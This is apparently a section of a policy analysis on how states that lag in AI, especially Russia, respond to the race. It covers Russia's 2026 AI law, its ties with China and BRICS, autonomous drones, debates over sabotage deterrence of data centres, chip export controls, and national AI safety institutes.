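The model of Armstrong and colleagues can't predict what level of safety a state will choose if it has no chance of winning, because its choice then has no effect on the result. In the example, a state with a capability of 0.4 loses to the leader even if it takes no precautions and the leader takes all of them. The model also doesn't let teams form alliances, steal, attack each other or sign treaties, which are most of the choices a lagging state has.

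Experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves raised a player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the main predictions, players were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

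In an unplanned analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players tended to choose the unsafe move after their opponent did. Players who were behind also chose it more often than those ahead, but this result is weaker because its statistical significance depended on which other variables the analysis included. The players who were behind were close enough to catch up, so they resemble DeepSeek more than Sber.

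### What a lagging state can do

| Option | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Build domestic models | Some chips, experienced engineers, a patient owner | Sber's GigaChat |
| Ally with a stronger state | Something to offer | The United Arab Emirates accepted American security rules and got chips |
| Concentrate on military uses | Cheap processors and a place to test them | Russian drones |
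| Seek international limits | Votes and diplomats | Austria sponsors UN resolutions on autonomous weapons |
| Steal or disrupt | Spies, hackers or missiles | Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centres |

The same fear can motivate several of these options, and a state can pursue all five at once. Russia is a useful test case because it has acted on most of them since 2022.

### The Russian AI law of 2026

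Putin signed Russia's first AI law on 26 July 2026. It applies to general-purpose models with more than a billion parameters, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). This threshold is low, since some models of that size run on a phone. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" only if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about 80,000 times the 1.2 × 10^20 needed to train a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. A government that mainly feared what the strongest models might do would probably have set its threshold much higher. Russia's threshold better suits controlling which models Russians use.

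The law creates two privileged categories, "sovereign" and "national" models. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* that both need a developer at least half owned by Russians and must process queries and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. The developer of a sovereign model must produce every component itself. A national model may contain foreign components under an open licence, so a Russian model built on Alibaba's Qwen could qualify. GigaChat is the obvious candidate for sovereign status, if Sber can show that it trained the model from scratch.

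The government may reserve some uses, such as state information systems, for models in these categories. Other models, including foreign ones, remain legal for other uses. Systems that already use them on 1 March 2027 may keep them until September 2032 if their data stays in Russia. The government evidently doesn't expect Russian models to replace them all soon.

Sovereign and national models must also comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Interfax quoted Dmitry Grigorenko, then a deputy prime minister, as saying this would give Russian AI "its own color". Alexander Shoitov, a deputy minister whose department drafted the law, said in April that AI should have mechanisms to censor both questions and answers, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*.

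Most of these rules fit the fear of dependence. The rules on ownership and location protect against a foreign shutdown, and the values test targets foreign ideas. State support for developers fits the fear of falling behind, as does letting them train sovereign and national models on published works without the copyright holders' permission. The official explanation mentions the safety of people and the state, but the two law firms' summaries describe no test for dangerous abilities or for whether a developer can control its model. Later regulations could add such tests. On the day of his November speech, Putin called for rules on what AI may not do without a human, according to Life.ru.

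The law also reflects what Russian companies can build. Few of them could have met the standard for sovereign models, so the government created a second category that they can qualify for using Chinese components. If fear of foreign technology had been the only influence, the government could have reserved every privilege for sovereign models.

Putin's AI commission, formed in February 2026, seems mainly concerned with getting people to use AI. Its members include representatives of Sber and Yandex, according to Vesti, a state news outlet. The ministers of finance, industry and digital development attended its second meeting, in July, as did Gref and the head of the online retailer Wildberries, according to the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026). At the meeting, the commission reviewed proposals for introducing AI.

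The main target in Russia's national AI strategy is an economic effect of 11.2 trillion roubles (roughly $140 billion), according to the Moskva news agency's *Комиссии по ИИ созданы в 89 регионах России*. Companies could contribute to this target as easily with Chinese models as with Russian ones, so it does little to encourage frontier research. Putin has proposed updating the strategy to run until 2036, Izvestia reports.

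### Work with China and BRICS

Ten days before Putin signed the law, Russia helped found the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 стран подписали соглашение об учреждении Всемирной организации сотрудничества* (2026) reports 29 founding states, including Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia. Iran and Vietnam signed about two weeks later, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. Vesti reports that the Russian government formally accepted the agreement on 18 November.

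Sputnik reports that the organisation's aims include wider access to AI technology and "safe" and "trustworthy" AI. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026) adds the aim of preventing digital inequality, which the AI race could make worse. These aims mostly fit a fear of exclusion. The safety aim is worded so generally that almost any government would sign up to it.

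Russian developers already rely on Chinese models, so if Russia's leaders objected to all dependence equally, they would be wary of an organisation based in Shanghai. They may distrust China less than the West, or they may have no other strong partner. Joining requires very little of Russia, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

Russia also presents itself as a supplier of AI. According to the Atlantic Council, Sber's deputy chief, Vedyakhin, told Reuters in June that the bank was courting countries from Latin America to Oceania that want their own AI but lack the money to develop it. He admitted that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones. The Atlantic Council expects Russia to look for buyers through its bilateral ties and the AI Alliance Network of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India and China.

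The Atlantic Council points out that the law does not settle whether a foreign buyer would get a copy of the model or only access to a service in Russia. A buyer with only access would depend on Russia in the way Putin says Russia must never depend on others.

### Drones, the United Nations and safety summits

Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in June 2025 that Russia was using a drone called the V2U, which can find and choose targets by itself. Its computer came from China and contained an American Nvidia Jetson processor. Such a drone can keep working after the enemy jams its radio link, so fear of losing to a better-equipped army is enough to explain why Russia wants it. A government that greatly feared losing control of AI would hesitate to let a machine choose whom to attack, though it might still decide that losing the war was worse.

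Russia's diplomats oppose new limits on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 states in the UN General Assembly voted for further talks on them, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The United States joined the opponents a year later. The capacity explanation predicts that Russia would resist rules in the area of AI where it is most competitive. But Russia resisted a treaty before 2022, so neither the chip embargo nor its wartime experience with drones created this position.

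Russia has been less obstructive about the UN's general AI bodies. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Russia could have demanded a vote but did not. It had little to lose, because the panel covers only non-military AI and neither body can inspect a laboratory or forbid anything.

Russia's absence from the AI safety summits is weak evidence of its beliefs about AI risk, because Britain did not invite it to the first one, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration that mentioned possible "catastrophic" harm from AI. Russia can still do research without an invitation, and the Institute for System Programming in Moscow has had a centre for "trusted AI" since 2021. The centre works largely on protecting models from attack, which fits the fear of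 misuse.

### The threat of sabotage

A lagging state that cannot build a frontier model can also try to steal one. Russia is not publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's parameters. If it did, it could probably run the model, but it would still lack the chips to train a successor.

The alternative is to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that powerful states will threaten to sabotage any rival that is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

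One argument is that if AI took over AI research, a state with a small lead might gain military dominance within months, and no promise it made could reassure its rivals. Rivals could attack the leader's data centres, which are too large to hide and hard to protect. They could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally use missiles. If the leader expects this, it may decide not to race.

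Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three premises and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones are true:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
2. China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

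Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. They are one analyst's judgements, but they show that the argument can fail at several points even if each step is more likely than not.

Delaney writes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot compete in AI any other way. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests that a state with weak AI, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models. Whether Russia would attack depends heavily on what its leaders believe about AI. Putin said in November 2026 that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, and a leader who really thinks so has little reason to attack a data centre over AI.

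*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, objects that sabotage usually only delays a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. An AI developer can restore a copy of the model saved before the attack. A state that believes it is about to win permanent dominance may accept a delay, so its rivals would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, with a much greater risk of war.

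MIRI also doubts that anyone could tell when to attack. Laboratories automate their research gradually, and outsiders cannot easily see how far this has gone. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will make states accept inspections, but MIRI replies that a state would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that states will struggle to observe each other's progress.

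Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has used one to take down the American power grid. They also expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would give rivals time to react. This is a reasonable defense of vague lines, but it doesn't help a state that can't see what its rival is doing. MIRI's proposal to watch chip factories and large concentrations of compute looks more practical because these are much easier to see.

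Ukraine's strikes on Yandex in October 2026 support the claim that data centres are vulnerable, at least within range of an enemy's drones. They are poor evidence about deterrence, because Ukraine was already at war with Russia and there was no superintelligence project for it to stop. They also show a weakness in Russia's position. If Russia and the United States attacked each other's data centres, Russia's would take much longer to recover, because sanctions make lost chips hard to replace.

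Two proposals from RAND, an American research organisation, would rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, which would leave an attacker with less to gain. But resilience would not reassure a lagging state, because it also makes the leader harder to stop.

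### Whether denying chips makes cooperation harder

A government that cannot buy chips may suspect that foreign proposals on AI safety are another way to hold it back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. A state that has smuggled in banned chips through middlemen also cannot let inspectors into its data centres without exposing its suppliers.

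The opposite view is that a state is more interested in limits on AI once it knows that it can't win the AI race. Denying chips to other states also gives the leading state something to offer in exchange for cooperation, as the United Arab Emirates' agreement with Washington shows. It also widens the leading state's margin, which may give that state time to be careful.

The race model shows how both effects could occur together. In the earlier example, with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety was 0.6. If export controls double the gap to 0.6 and change nothing else, the leader can take full precautions. But if they also double the enmity to 1, its safety stays at 0.6. Nobody has measured how much the real controls have changed either quantity.

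In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) criticise the assumption that rivals will race whatever one side does, and argue that racing makes them more likely to race. If they are right, the effect of a chip ban depends partly on whether the state that imposes it is also racing. Rivals would find a ban less threatening if it came with an offer of mutual limits than if the state imposing it were racing for dominance.

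China's conduct suggests that chip controls don't rule out cooperation on AI risk. China signed the Bletchley declaration about two weeks after the United States tightened its controls in October 2023. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But none of these steps required China to give up any AI research. The two countries might have agreed on more without the controls, or China might have been less willing to talk if it had been ahead in AI.

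Russia is a worse test because it lost access to chips as punishment for a war that also ended most of its other cooperation with Western states. Lifting the chip ban alone would probably not make Russia a partner in safety research.

### States that pay for research on loss of control

The British government set up its institute for AI safety in 2023 and funds it with about £66 million a year. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Its partners included the Canadian government's safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic.

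That fund would buy about 500 to 670 H100s at the prices used earlier, whereas Sber reportedly has about 9,000 GPUs. Russia could therefore pay for a similar programme, and researchers could do much of the work on open-weight models. Neither the chip shortage nor a lack of money explains why it hasn't done so, which supports the view that beliefs about AI risk matter. A shortage of suitable researchers, or a war that takes priority over everything else, could still be part of the reason.

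Britain has some advantages that aren't part of its budget. Leading American companies let its institute test their models before release, which they would be very unlikely to do for a Russian institute. Google DeepMind is based in London, so British officials could hire and consult people who had worked on frontier models.

France is a closer comparison for Britain, because their economies are about the same size and both have good researchers. In early 2025 France created its own institute, INESIA, mainly by coordinating existing public bodies, and the summit it hosted in Paris that February put more emphasis on investment and adoption. France seems less worried than Britain about loss of control, but it also has Mistral to protect, while Britain's best-known laboratory belongs to an American company. A government with no national developer near the frontier has less to lose by worrying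 about frontier models, so the two countries may differ as much because of their commercial interests as because of their beliefs.

Several other non-leading states have founded safety institutes. Japan did so in February 2024, and South Korea and Canada followed that November. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. India announced an institute in January 2025, with more emphasis on Indian languages and social conditions. Readers can infer little from an institute's name about which risks its government fears, because work on bias, fraud and loss of control can all be called safety.
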